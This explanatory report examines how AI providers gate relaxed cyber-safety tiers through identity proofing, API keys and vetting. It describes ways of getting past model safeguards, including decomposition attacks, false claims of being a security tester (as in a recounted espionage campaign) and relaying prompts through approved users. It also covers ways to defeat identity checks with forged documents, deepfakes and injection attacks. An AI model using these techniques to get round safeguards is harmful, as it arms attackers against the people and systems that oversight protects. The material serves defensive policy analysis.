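# Authentication and access control for tiered AI safety policies

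## Safety tiers, accounts and API keys

A penetration tester breaks into computer systems with the owner's permission, to find weak points before an attacker does. Part of the work is writing exploits, which are programs that use a flaw in software to take control of it. Suppose a tester asks an AI model for a working exploit against a known flaw in a mail server, and a criminal sends the identical request. The company running the model wants to help the tester and refuse the criminal, but it cannot tell them apart from the text of the request. More context in the prompt would help little, because users supply that context and can easily make it up, as Wybitul (2025) points out in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*.

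Some AI providers, the companies that run models and sell access to them, now check certain customers in advance and loosen the safety rules for them. Access control for tiered safety policies consists of the identity checks, accounts, credentials and monitoring meant to limit the looser rules to those customers.

A *safeguard* is any measure that stops or limits harmful use of a model, such as refusals the provider has trained into the model, classifiers (separate programs that read prompts and answers and block some of them), monitoring and account bans. Ordinary customers get the *default tier*, which has the standard safeguards. A *relaxed tier* loosens some of these safeguards for approved customers and keeps the rest. For example, a firm approved for exploit development under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* is still subject to the same biology safeguards as everyone else.

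*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) argued that developers should keep potentially dangerous models on their own servers and give people controlled access to them. The developer could then vet users and offer "tiered access for different types of actors". Shevlane's early example was GPT-3, which OpenAI at first opened only to users it had approved. By 2025 Anthropic was exempting some manually vetted users from certain classifier restrictions. Identity-gated tiers became regular products in 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a pilot for security work in February. By April, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*, individuals could verify their identity, companies could apply for whole teams, and customers already in the program could request further tiers.

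### Proofing, authentication and authorisation

People often use "verification" to mean several separate checks that happen between an applicant presenting a passport and the model giving an answer. NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes these checks in its digital identity guidelines, the current revision of which it issued in July 2025. A small penetration-testing firm that wants a relaxed tier would go through them in the following order.

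*Identity proofing* establishes, usually once, that an applicant is a particular real person or organisation. The firm sends the provider its legal name, address and business registration number, and the director who fills in the form shows a passport and perhaps takes a live selfie. If the provider is satisfied, it approves the firm's account. NIST's *Glossary* uses a separate term, enrolment, for giving a proofed applicant an account and linking that account to a means of proving ownership later.

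*Authentication* means checking at each login or request that the caller holds a credential belonging to a known account. Some weeks after the approval, a program on one of the firm's machines sends the model a request for the mail-server exploit, along with a secret string. The provider's server authenticates the request by finding the string in its records under the firm's name.

*Authorisation* means deciding what an authenticated account may do, including which tier applies to it. The server looks up which part of the firm's account the string belongs to, finds the relaxed tier switched on there, and lets the model answer. If the same request had come from the part of the account used for marketing, where the tier was not switched on, the standard safeguards would have applied.

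Only the first of these checks uses the passport. When the exploit request arrives, the server checks a string and infers from it which firm sent the request. Under NIST's definition of authentication, the claimant proves "possession and control" of something bound to the account to show that they are the account's owner. If the criminal has obtained the string, every check can work as designed and the criminal still gets the exploit.

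These definitions are also hard to apply to AI services. NIST wrote its guidelines for natural persons, who can touch a security key or look into a camera. But much of the traffic to a model comes from unattended programs, which can only present credentials that somebody has stored for them.

### Whom the provider can see

In the simplest case, a customer types prompts into the provider's own website. A request for a relaxed tier often passes through intermediaries, though, and each one makes it harder for the provider to see who is making the request.

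The first may belong to a cloud platform, a company such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) that rents out computing and resells access to models. How much the provider sees then depends on who runs the model. Under the arrangement described in Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*, Anthropic runs the model and AWS handles authentication, access control and billing. On Amazon Bedrock, a different product, AWS runs copies of the models in accounts that the model providers cannot enter, and AWS states that providers therefore have no access to logs, prompts or answers. Where a provider requires human review of customers' activity, AWS does the review and the content stays inside its systems. Anthropic, however, says that Bedrock does not yet support the human review its cyber programme requires by default, and for now the programme admits only a limited class of Bedrock customers. The two companies'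 documents do not quite match, so the division of labour seems unsettled, but a provider that sells a relaxed tier through Bedrock has to rely on AWS to monitor how it is used.

The next party is the customer organisation, which signs the terms and pays the bill. The provider knows it better than any other party. On Anthropic's own service, the headers of each successful response to an ordinary model request include the IDs of the organisation and the subdivision that the credential belongs to, as Anthropic's *Workspaces* explains, but they don't name a person.

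The provider can trace activity to an individual employee or contractor only if that person uses their own credentials. Often, though, a team sets up a service account, which identifies a program instead of a person, and the activity of everyone who works on the program appears under that account. A contractor who borrows an employee's credential looks to the provider like the employee.

The last group is the customer's own users, the people who open an app or website that the customer has built on the model. They normally hold no credential from the provider. Anyone who opens a web page can read its code, so providers tell customers to keep the credential on their own server, which receives the page's requests and forwards them to the provider. All these requests then arrive under one credential, however many users there are. It is very hard for the provider to distinguish this recommended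 design from a customer quietly letting the public use access meant for its own staff.

The provider learns only what the customer chooses to pass on about these users. An *end-user identifier* is a label that the customer's application attaches to each request so that the provider can tell its users apart. OpenAI recommends these labels but doesn't require them, and asks customers to scramble the underlying email address or user number first so that they don't send personal information. Labelling lets OpenAI block only the offending user instead of the whole organisation. Otherwise, if an organisation's requests to GPT-5 repeatedly trip the classifiers, OpenAI sends a warning, and if they continue past a deadline, usually seven days, it cuts off the whole organisation's access to the model. Labels also matter at OpenRouter, an intermediary that passes requests on to many providers. A customer's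 unlabelled users share one identity with those providers, so a block triggered by one user can apply to the customer's entire account.

However, the labels depend on the customer's honesty. OpenAI asks customers to stop blocked users from opening new accounts, which it cannot do itself. A dishonest customer could give many people the same label or give one person many labels. For now, providers address this gap with written rules. OpenAI forbids customers to resell its relaxed cyber tiers or open them to outside users, and Anthropic may remove a customer from its programme for using it to serve others without separate approval.

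### What a request contains

A program reaches the model through an API (application programming interface), a fixed format for requests that the provider's servers accept over the web. A request has an address, a few header lines, and a body that names the model and holds the prompt. The opening of a request to Anthropic looks roughly like this:

```
POST /v1/messages
Authorization: Bearer sk-ant-api...
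```

The long string beginning with "sk-ant-api" is the *API key*, a secret that a program sends with each request to identify the account it acts for. The customer generates it once on the provider's website and copies it to wherever the program runs. OpenAI's API expects a credential in the same kind of header line, and OpenAI's *API Overview* warns customers never to put a key into code that runs in a browser or an app. The server uses the key to look up the account and its tier. Claims in the prompt about the sender's job or intentions don't affect this lookup.

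According to *Authentication*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, a personal API key acts as the employee who owns it and stops working when that employee loses access to the organisation. A service account key acts as the service account and keeps working after its creator leaves. Anthropic now advises customers to replace an older kind of key, which belongs to a subdivision of the organisation rather than to a person or service account. This older kind also keeps working after its creator leaves, so a former employee who kept a copy would still have access until the key expired or somebody disabled it.

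The safety tier attaches to these subdivisions. Anthropic calls them workspaces and allows an organisation 100 by default. OpenAI calls them projects and allows 2,000, according to OpenAI's *Managing projects in the API platform*. Each has its own members, service accounts, keys and spending limits, so a bank can keep its customer chatbot separate from its security team. Every request to Anthropic's API runs in exactly one workspace. Some keys work only in the workspace their owner created them for. Others work in any workspace their owner can access, and the caller specifies which one in an extra header.

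For API customers, Anthropic and OpenAI enable a relaxed cyber tier only for particular workspaces or projects, never for an organisation's default one. This keeps the tier away from most of the customer's traffic, but it also leaves the customer responsible for much of the work of controlling access. An administrator decides who joins the workspace or project. Anyone with a developer role can then create keys in an ordinary Anthropic workspace, and any member can in an OpenAI project. The provider has vetted the organisation, and perhaps the person who applied, but it may know very little about the colleague who created the key being used.

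### Bearer credentials

The word "Bearer" in the header line marks a *bearer credential*, which works for whoever holds it, with no further proof of who they are. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), the internet standard that describes this way of sending credentials, defines a bearer token as one that any holder can use "in any way that any other party in possession of it can". The holder does not have to show possession of a cryptographic key, a second secret that would stay on the owner's machine rather than being sent with the request. A bearer credential is therefore more like a banknote than a bank card with a PIN.

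Jones and Hardt say that holders must protect bearer tokens in storage and in transit, and they require every implementation to encrypt the connection. Encryption protects against eavesdroppers on the network, but not against an engineer who pastes a key into a public file, lends it to a friend or sells it. OpenAI also accepts short-lived access tokens, which are still bearer credentials until they expire.

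This weakens one of the original arguments for keeping models behind an interface. Shevlane observed that information is easily passed on, so a developer who gives model files to a select group cannot be sure the files will stay there, whereas a developer with an API can make people log in. But an API key is also information, and because it is only a few dozen characters long, it is much easier to pass on than a model. The advantage of a key is that the provider can cancel it if someone notices it has leaked.

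It follows that a relaxed tier is only as restricted as the most easily obtained credential that unlocks it, though this claim is harder to establish than to state. Obtaining a credential includes stealing, borrowing or buying it, or applying for it under false pretences. Suppose seventy-five vetted testers each log in with a hardware security key, but a forgotten script contains a working API key for the same workspace. By this reasoning, the vetting and hardware keys do little to restrict the tier, because anyone who can read the script can access it. Consistent with this, Anthropic requires customers to turn off API keys altogether in workspaces that use its two most permissive cyber tiers.

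The claim may overstate the risk, because a provider can tie a credential to one machine or network so that a stolen copy won't work elsewhere. The provider can also watch for use that doesn't match a key's usual pattern and cut off access before much harm is done. But the claim may also understate the risk, because an approved tester who keeps every credential secure can still enter a criminal's prompts and send back the answers, a practice known as *relaying*. The criminal then gets the exploit without ever obtaining a credential.

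## Why relaxed safeguards require verified users

The case for vetting and special workspaces, instead of one set of safeguards for everybody, rests on *dual-use* requests, which serve a legitimate purpose for one person and a harmful one for another. The request for a mail-server exploit is one example. OpenAI gave a more everyday one in its February 2026 announcement: a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code" might come from a developer who plans to fix them or from someone who wants to break into a system that runs the code.

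### What the text of a request leaves out

A filter that reads only text can't distinguish a penetration tester from a criminal who sends the same request, so it must either refuse the tester or help the criminal. Making the filter stricter or looser changes how often each mistake happens, but no setting gets both cases right. Wybitul calls these mistakes over-refusals and under-refusals. OpenAI acknowledged over-refusals in February, when it wrote that restrictions meant to prevent harm had long created friction for people doing good-faith security work.

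Under-refusals also give attackers a way around otherwise sound refusals. In a *decomposition attack*, the attacker splits a task that the model would refuse into ordinary questions that it will answer, then combines the answers. A filter can't stop this by checking each question separately, because many students and professionals ask the same questions.

Wybitul proposes refusing ambiguous requests by default and letting users unlock particular subjects through verification. An identity check might unlock moderately risky material, and a professional certificate the riskiest. Providers could use such a system to answer requests they now refuse from everyone, or to restrict answers they now give to everyone. The first use takes nothing away from ordinary users, since anyone who declines the check gets the same refusal as before. The second would deny unverified users some answers they now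 get, though Wybitul estimates that even a crude rule requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. For comparison, Constitutional Classifiers, a filtering system that Anthropic researchers developed, wrongly refuses about 0.5%. These are rough estimates, and nobody had tried the proposal on users when Wybitul wrote.

In the cyber tiers, approved customers get help that the default tier refuses, but the default tier has also become stricter as the models have improved. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published in September before the release of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it expected the model's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intended. It warned that they might stop some legitimate work, including tasks with no obvious connection to security.

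Better classifiers don't remove the need for relaxed tiers, because a tester and a criminal can openly make the same request in the same words. Classifiers have improved at recognizing disguised requests. On OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden help, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. But these tests use only requests that OpenAI has already decided to disallow, so a model that refused everything would score 100%.

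Classifiers can judge such requests better when they can use more than a single message. An agent's earlier actions might reveal that the "test" server belongs to a hospital that never authorized a test. OpenAI says it has improved how its safeguards handle context across conversations, and it applies a stricter limit to accounts it assesses as higher risk. A classifier that relies on account information will make mistakes if someone other than the owner is using the account, so authentication becomes more important as classifiers use more of this information.

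### Claiming to be a security tester

The easiest way to learn about a user is to ask. Safety training teaches models to consider how legitimate a request seems, but users can invent their answers. Wybitul cites published attacks that use invented answers, and others that make models less sensitive to context.

Hackers used the same approach in a real espionage campaign in 2025, which Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operators told Claude, Anthropic's model, that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and that it was helping with defensive testing. Their software split each attack into small technical jobs that looked legitimate on their own, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked, and gave them to separate copies of Claude. The group targeted about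 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins and estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work.

The group relied mainly on open-source penetration-testing tools, so its software also looked much like a real security firm's. Anthropic eventually detected the sustained activity, then spent ten days working out the extent of the campaign and banning accounts as it found them.

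This is Anthropic's own account of a single case. It shows that a false claim about employment helped skilled, well-funded operators get past a model with extensive safety training, but it doesn't show how often such claims work. An experimenter could measure that by sending a model the same requests under several claimed professions and with no claimed profession, then comparing the refusal rates. Even a modest effect would be useful to attackers, because they can easily try again with a different story.

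Verification lets the provider check the claim. The operators would have needed a registered company, a named person willing to vouch for the work, and perhaps a history in the security industry. A state agency could probably meet these requirements by setting up a front company or taking over a real firm's account. But that would take longer than typing a sentence, and if the provider banned the account, the agency would lose an identity that is hard to replace.

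However, verifying a user's identity doesn't establish their intent. A penetration tester with a clean record might want revenge on a former employer, or might probe a system whose owner never agreed to a test. Penetration testing is legal only with permission from the target's owner, and a passport check doesn't establish that the tester has it.

Identity checks don't reveal a user's intentions, which is a good reason not to rely on them alone. They can still be worthwhile if they make malicious requests rarer among approved customers than among the general public. Some criminals will fail the check or never attempt it. Others could pass but will be more careful once the provider can give their names to the police. Wybitul sees the cheaper identity checks, which cost under $2 per user, mainly as a deterrent and a way to leave a trail for investigators.

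OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (April 2026) similarly argues that risk depends on the user and the level of access as well as on the model. The company wants stronger verification along with "clearer signals of intent, and better visibility into use". It also warned that its more permissive models might come with limitations where it can't see what customers are doing. These cases include access through another company's platform and *zero data retention*, an arrangement under which the provider does not store a customer's prompts and outputs. Approved users remain subject to OpenAI's rules against stealing data, creating malware and testing systems without authorisation.

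Deterrence does little against a group that works for a foreign government and does not fear arrest. It also depends on the provider's records identifying a person, which they may not do if people share credentials. Verification also has drawbacks for honest users, because linking names to prompts creates a risk of surveillance and leaks, as Wybitul notes, and document requirements can exclude independent researchers.

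### What the safeguards hold back

Verifying users is worth the trouble only if the safeguards are holding back something dangerous. Some of the best recent evidence on this is in the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026. The institute, a government body that tests advanced models, switched off the cyber safeguards on both models and had the models attack Zero Energy, a simulated company network. Unlike the institute's earlier test networks, this one had no deliberately planted way in.

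*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a simulated company that did sensitive commercial research and had a network with separate corporate, management and research sections. Each model started on a machine connected to the network but had no login credentials for the network. Its goal was to take administrative control of the Windows systems in the research section without human help.

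*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Progress over the year had been quick. In April, the AI Security Institute had reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish an easier simulated network, in 3 of 10 attempts.

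A real attack would differ in several ways. Zero Energy had automated protection but no security staff to notice and respond to an intruder. It was smaller than most company networks, and the institute had turned off one group of Windows protections for technical reasons. A configuration mistake also gave the models more initial access than the institute intended. However, the models might have done better with more time, better tools or human guidance.

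The most important qualification for tiered access is that the institute tested the models with cyber safeguards off, so the results do not show how much the safeguards would have prevented. The test also did not exactly reproduce a relaxed tier. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), OpenAI offers approved security users a more permissive version of GPT-6.2 Astra through a programme called Daybreak and continues to monitor how they use it.

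OpenAI's own tests of GPT-6 Astra better reflect what an approved customer gets, because the company ran them with the access that a relaxed tier called Daybreak Blue provides. One test used 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. GPT-6 Astra ran arbitrary code far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

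A customer with relaxed safeguards, or someone who has obtained that customer's credentials, has a very capable tool for attacking software. The median cost of $168 is trivial for a criminal gang and will keep few people out, so preventing misuse depends mostly on the provider's safeguards and access controls.

The same abilities are valuable for defence. A company could use such a model to find the route into its own network before an intruder does. OpenAI said in April that Codex Security, its tool for finding and fixing software flaws, had contributed to fixes for more than 3,000 critical and high-severity vulnerabilities since its recent launch. The tool is separate from the relaxed tiers, but the figure suggests how much defensive work an overcautious filter might hinder.

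### When loosening a safeguard pays

A simple calculation shows how these benefits and harms trade off. Take the requests that the standard safeguards would block and a relaxed tier would answer. Let *q* be the share of them that is malicious. Let *b* be the average benefit of answering a legitimate request and *h* the average harm of answering a malicious one. The average gain from answering is then

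```
(1 - q) × b  -  q × h
```

This is positive when

```
q < b / (b + h)
```

Suppose a legitimate request brings a benefit of b = 1 and a malicious one does harm of h = 1000. The tier then does more good than harm if fewer than one request in 1,001, or about 0.1%, is malicious. These values, like the others in this calculation, are illustrative.

If verification reduces the malicious share of requests to 0.01%, that share is well below the limit. Each request brings an average gain of about 0.9, because the expected harm offsets only a tenth of the benefit. If the provider loosened the same safeguard for the public, and 0.5% of the public's requests were malicious, each request would bring an average loss of about 4, even though 199 out of 200 were legitimate.

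Both *b* and *h* measure what the answer adds to what the person could have done anyway. If a criminal could find the same exploit with a search engine, answering the request does little extra harm. This matters for one of the most common objections to gated access, which is that checking users' identities is pointless because attackers can get similar help from *open-weight models*. The developers of these models publish the model files for anyone to download, so no provider controls who uses them.

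Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen more AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency attributes the attackers' lower costs largely to widely available hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". It adds that the weaknesses they exploit are not new. Restricting the best commercial models may do little to prevent attacks of this kind.

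The objection is weaker for abilities that open models don't yet have. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, never solved Zero Energy in the institute's tests, while two newer models solved it every time. GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different prompting, but the contrast suggests that being even a few months behind can matter a great deal. An attacker whose open model performed like GPT-5.6 Sol would have good reason to want access to GPT-6.2 Astra. Some attackers buy from illegal resellers, which also suggests that open models don't meet all their needs, although they may just want low prices or convenience.

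Access controls may be useful for only a limited time. In February, OpenAI predicted that many cyber-capable models, including open-weight ones, would soon be widely available, and gave this as a reason to get its own models to defenders first. Once an open model offers the same help, the provider can move that help into the default tier and verify users only for newer abilities.

Open models do not always make it safer to relax a safeguard. The limit depends on the ratio of harm to benefit, and defenders can download open models too. If an open model removes nine tenths of both the extra harm and the extra benefit, the limit stays the same, although less is at stake overall. The limit rises only if open models are a better substitute for attackers than for defenders. This could happen if, for example, companies were reluctant to run unfamiliar models on their own networks and criminals were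 not.

### How outsiders change the calculation

So far the calculation has assumed that only verified customers use the tier. Suppose instead that a share *s* of the requests comes from outsiders who have borrowed, stolen or bought access, or who get an approved user to relay their prompts. The malicious share of all requests becomes

```
q = (1 - s) × q_verified  +  s × q_outsider
```

Setting this equal to b / (b + h) gives the largest share of outsiders the tier can bear before it does more harm than good:

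```
s = (b / (b + h) - q_verified) / (q_outsider - q_verified)
```

This example assumes that a malicious request does 1,000 times as much harm as a legitimate request does good, and that 0.01% of verified users' requests are malicious. If 0.5% of unverified users' requests are malicious, the relaxed tier does more harm than good once those users make more than about 18% of its requests. If 5% are malicious, the threshold falls to about 1.8%, and the expected net harm from one unverified user's request cancels the expected gains from about 55 verified users' requests.

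The result also depends heavily on the assumed harm:

| Harm of a malicious request, with b = 1 | Largest malicious share at which the tier pays | Outsider share at which it stops paying, if 0.5% of outsiders' requests are malicious | The same, if 5% are malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.99% | never | 20% |
| 1,000 | 0.10% | 18% | 1.8% |
| 5,000 | 0.02% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| 10,000 | just under 0.01% | does not pay even without outsiders | does not pay even without outsiders |

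At a harm of 100, a provider could be fairly relaxed about shared keys. At 5,000, with the worse group of outsiders, the tier's benefits disappear if one request in 500 comes from an outsider. At 10,000, the tier isn't justified even if every credential stays with its owner, so the provider would need better vetting or stronger remaining safeguards. As a provider's models become more dangerous, an arrangement that worked for one model may let too many outsiders use the next.

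The share of outsiders who are malicious matters just as much, and there is reason to expect it to be higher than among ordinary users. People whose requests the default tier answers don't need a relaxed one, and those who do need it and can pass the checks can apply. That leaves people who want what the default tier refuses but can't or won't get verified. Some are legitimate researchers whom the checks exclude, but criminals also fit this description well.

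For example, if one default-tier request in a thousand came from an attacker, attackers were 50 times as likely as other people to seek relaxed access, and everyone sent requests at the same rate, attackers would make up about 4.8% of the outsiders' traffic. That is close to the worse of the two cases above.

This reasoning applies best when buyers know what they are getting. Someone who buys a cheap key to do homework or write marketing copy may not know that it belongs to a workspace with relaxed cyber safeguards. As a group, such buyers could be about as harmless as the general public. The cyber security centre's remark about illegal resellers shows that some buyers of resold access are attackers, but not what share they make up or whether any of the access they bought had relaxed safeguards.

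The model's simplifications could also change a provider's decision. It averages the harm from malicious requests, although most probably achieve nothing and a very few might contribute to a disaster. A provider mainly concerned with avoiding disaster would want a stricter limit than one based on the average. The model also assumes that an outsider's legitimate request is worth as much as a verified customer's, and that vetting stays equally good as the programme grows. The second assumption is doubtful for a programme like OpenAI's, which by April was expanding to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams.

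Counting requests is also difficult because one automated user can send more of them than a large staff. Suppose an approved firm has 100 testers who each send 200 requests a day, for a total of 20,000. If an outsider with the firm's key runs an agent that sends two requests a second for an hour, that one person adds 7,200 requests, or 26% of the day's total traffic. This pace is realistic, since the espionage group's software ran at several operations per second. But thousands of requests may belong to a single attack, and each would then account for only a small fraction of its harm. For agents, counting complete tasks probably makes more sense. The formulas still work if *b*, *h* and all the shares also refer to tasks.

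Finally, the model does not include detection. If the provider notices the outsider after ten minutes and cancels the key, an attack that needs 15 hours will probably fail. Such detection lowers *h* and lets the tier tolerate more leakage. It helps much less when the outsider wants a single exploit, since the first answer may be enough.

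## Checking who an applicant is

A relaxed tier does more good than harm only if its verified users send few malicious requests, and that depends on how hard it is for the wrong person to get verified. Anthropic and OpenAI ask applicants to prove who they are, and for their more permissive tiers they also ask for evidence of legitimate security work. Banks and governments have long checked identities, and NIST has set measurable standards for it. Deciding whether someone is a trustworthy penetration tester depends much more on the reviewer's judgement than checking identity does.

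### Checking a person

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) divide identity proofing into three steps. *Resolution* means collecting enough information to pick out one real person. *Validation* means checking that the person's documents are genuine and the details on them are accurate. *Verification*, in NIST's narrow sense, means checking that the applicant is the person the government issued the document to.

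An individual applying to Anthropic needs a physical passport, driver's licence or national identity card and a phone with a camera. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says that Persona, an outside identity-checking company, collects the images. Anthropic rejects photocopies, screenshots, employee badges and IDs stored on a phone. The applicant may also have to take a live selfie. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* reports that software turns the selfie into a numerical description of the face, called a template, and compares it with the photo on the document. Applicants get several attempts because a blurry photo is enough to fail the check.

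OpenAI uses Persona too. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* describes a government ID check, know-your-customer checks (a banking term for establishing who a customer is) and other signals, such as the health of the applicant's device. Individual applicants must be at least 18 and secure their account with a hardware key before they can start.

### Checking an organisation

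Anyone can copy a company's name, address and registration number from its website, so Anthropic also has to connect the company to the person filling in the form. That person must show a photo ID, use an email address at the company's domain if it has one, and be an owner or administrator of the company's Anthropic account. A company that reaches Claude through a cloud platform also runs a command in its cloud account, which proves that the applicant administers that account.

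Being an administrator proves little if the account is new, because whoever creates an account administers it. An impostor could register a domain that resembles a real firm's, open an account and apply under the firm's registration number. To catch this, the reviewer would have to confirm that the domain belongs to the registered company.

Any employee of an organisation can start its application to OpenAI, but an administrator must approve and submit it. The enterprise form asks about the organisation, its main contact and its intended use of the models. The person submitting it then goes through a government ID check and provides basic business details. OpenAI has a separate verification process for organisations that use its API. One ID can verify only one organisation every 90 days under that process, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI与Anthropic要求用户验证身份，AI匿名时代终结* (2026), which slows anyone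 trying to open many accounts with a single passport.

Both companies describe an ID check on the person who applies for the organisation, but not on each colleague who will use the tier. Anthropic's middle tier allows up to 75 users. After approval, an administrator can add people from the team named in the original application without submitting a new one. Anthropic relies on the organisation's own background checks for these people.

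### Checking the work

Anthropic asks applicants for its lowest tier, Defense Access, to describe their security work. Red Team Access, which covers penetration testing and exploit development, requires evidence that varies by type of applicant.

An in-house red team, which attacks its own employer's systems to test them, first has to show that the employer has a real security programme. It can use the cybersecurity section of the latest annual report, a current security certificate, or a bug bounty programme that has, for at least 12 months, paid outsiders who report flaws. It names the team and its leader, and confirms that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It also needs one proof of skill, such as a recognised certification in offensive security, published research or a redacted test report.

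A penetration-testing firm may need only one proof in its own name, such as an accreditation from a body like CREST, which assesses testing companies, or a recent credit in the CVE catalogue, the public list of known software flaws. A smaller firm with no such proof must have been in business for at least a year, publish information about its services and employ at least two certified testers. It must also supply a redacted test report, contract summary or client reference from the past 12 months.

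Anthropic asks for evidence that it can check independently, such as an entry in a public register, and warns that a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. Public records are sensible to ask for, but a CVE credit mostly proves skill, and a skilled attacker can earn one by finding a flaw and reporting it properly. A client reference is probably better evidence of good faith, because another organisation has trusted the applicant with its systems. Redacted reports are harder to check, since the redactions may remove the names of people a reviewer would want to call. When a team confirms that it always gets permission, the reviewer learns its stated practice but doesn't see the permission for any future test.

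Applicants must also attest that they have certain security controls in place. These include multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires a second proof besides a password. The requirements and target review times rise with the tier:

| Anthropic tier | Who can apply | Evidence about the work | Controls the organisation attests to | Target review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Description of the security work | MFA and API keys replaced at least every seven days, with stricter login and key rules from 15 December 2026 | Two days |
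| Red Team Access | Organisations | Proof of a security programme, accreditation, vulnerability credits or past tests, depending on the applicant | Phishing-resistant MFA, weekly key replacement, company-domain accounts, organisation-controlled devices, outbound network controls and background checks | Two weeks, but currently longer because of high demand |
| Specialized Access | Organisations | Proof of authority to test critical systems, and details of work that Red Team Access blocks | The Red Team controls, plus single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection | None |

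Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access "in collaboration with the US government". The tier is for testing systems such as power grids and interbank transfer infrastructure, where a mistaken approval could be disastrous. The government may know things about an applicant that aren't in a business register. Anthropic does not name the agency or say whether the agency can veto an applicant. A European grid operator might reasonably hesitate to describe its most sensitive testing to a foreign government.

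Applicants who ask for more than they qualify for can still get a lower tier while they wait, and rejected applicants can try again after seven days.

OpenAI has two tiers, Daybreak Blue and the more permissive Daybreak Red. Individuals can apply only for Blue. OpenAI weighs identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". Users with Red access need further approval to use GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI's most specialised cyber model. OpenAI's Daybreak guide has no detailed list of acceptable evidence like Anthropic's and gives no target review time, so applicants know less about what to prepare or how long to wait.

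### How strong the identity check is

NIST grades identity proofing by *identity assurance level* (IAL). The level depends partly on the strength of the evidence, which NIST rates as fair, strong or superior. A phone account or a student card is fair evidence, and a physical driver's licence is strong. A passport is superior if the checker validates the digital signature on its chip.

- **IAL1** requires one piece of evidence of any of these strengths. The checker compares the applicant's details with a reliable source and confirms that the evidence belongs to the applicant, for example by sending a code to a known address. NIST designed this level to stop mass automated enrolment and invented identities.
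- **IAL2** requires one superior piece of evidence, two strong ones, or a strong one and a fair one, with stricter checks that they belong to the applicant. It should also stop basic forgery and the use of stolen documents.
- **IAL3** requires the same amount of evidence, but a trained agent must deal directly with the applicant at a physical site and keep a biometric sample, such as a facial image. NIST intends it for more sophisticated attackers.

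Anthropic and OpenAI don't give a NIST level in their guides to these programmes, so placing them on this scale requires interpretation. A driver's licence with a matching selfie is one strong piece of evidence, enough for IAL1 but one piece short of IAL2. A passport could satisfy IAL2's evidence rule if Persona reads the chip, but a photo of the passport counts only as strong evidence. Confirming that the applicant controls a phone account could supply the missing piece. Anthropic's check therefore looks roughly like IAL1 plus a face comparison, which IAL1 doesn't require. OpenAI's additional checks may bring it closer to IAL2, but it hasn't published enough detail to tell. Neither company describes the on-site session that IAL3 requires.

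Anthropic's higher tiers seem to require about the same identity check as its lower ones. The extra evidence they require concerns the organisation and its work, which NIST's levels don't measure because the guidelines cover only natural persons. An organisation applying to test a power grid may therefore have a much stronger record than one applying for Defense Access, even though the people submitting the forms show the same kind of ID.

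### Forged documents and fake faces

Under NIST's limits, an automated document check may accept up to 10% of forgeries and reject up to 10% of genuine documents. A face comparison may match the wrong person at most once in 10,000 tries and reject the right person at most once in 100. A system that only just met these limits would wrongly reject about 11% of honest applicants on their first try.

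If a criminal buys a forged licence with their own photo on it, the selfie will match, so only the document checks can catch the forgery. NIST allows the automated check to let through at most one such forgery in ten. At that rate, a criminal who made three independent attempts would succeed about 27% of the time, though Persona may do much better than NIST requires. A good checker would also notice repeated attempts and compare the licence with official records, which would force the forger to use a real person's details.

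Someone with a stolen passport has a genuine document, but their face doesn't match it. They could hold a mask or a screen up to the camera, and NIST requires systems to accept fewer than 7% of such impersonation attempts. They could also use an *injection attack*, which bypasses the camera and feeds a fake video straight into the checking software. NIST requires checkers to use technical controls against this, such as detecting virtual cameras, but warns that no form of remote proofing is completely safe from it.

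Most of the recent measurements come from companies that sell identity checks, and their findings are mixed. Entrust's *The Professionalization of Fraud* reports that document fraud fell from 3.1% to 2.5% in 2026, the lowest rate in the company's data, while sophisticated attacks made up a larger share. Entrust's *Deepfakes, Social Engineering, and Injection Attacks on the Rise* (2025) links deepfakes (AI-generated or AI-altered images and videos) to one in five biometric fraud attempts and reports a 40% annual rise in injection attacks.

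LexisNexis Risk Solutions (2026) reported a 180% annual increase in deepfake fraud attacks. Lagonsin (2026), in *Deepfake fraud attacks rise 180% as identity checks fail*, reports that only one in every 100 failed checks in the company's data involved a deepfake. This figure isn't directly comparable with Entrust's one in five. People also fail checks for innocent reasons such as bad lighting, so deepfakes can be rare among failed checks but still common among attempts to fool a face check.

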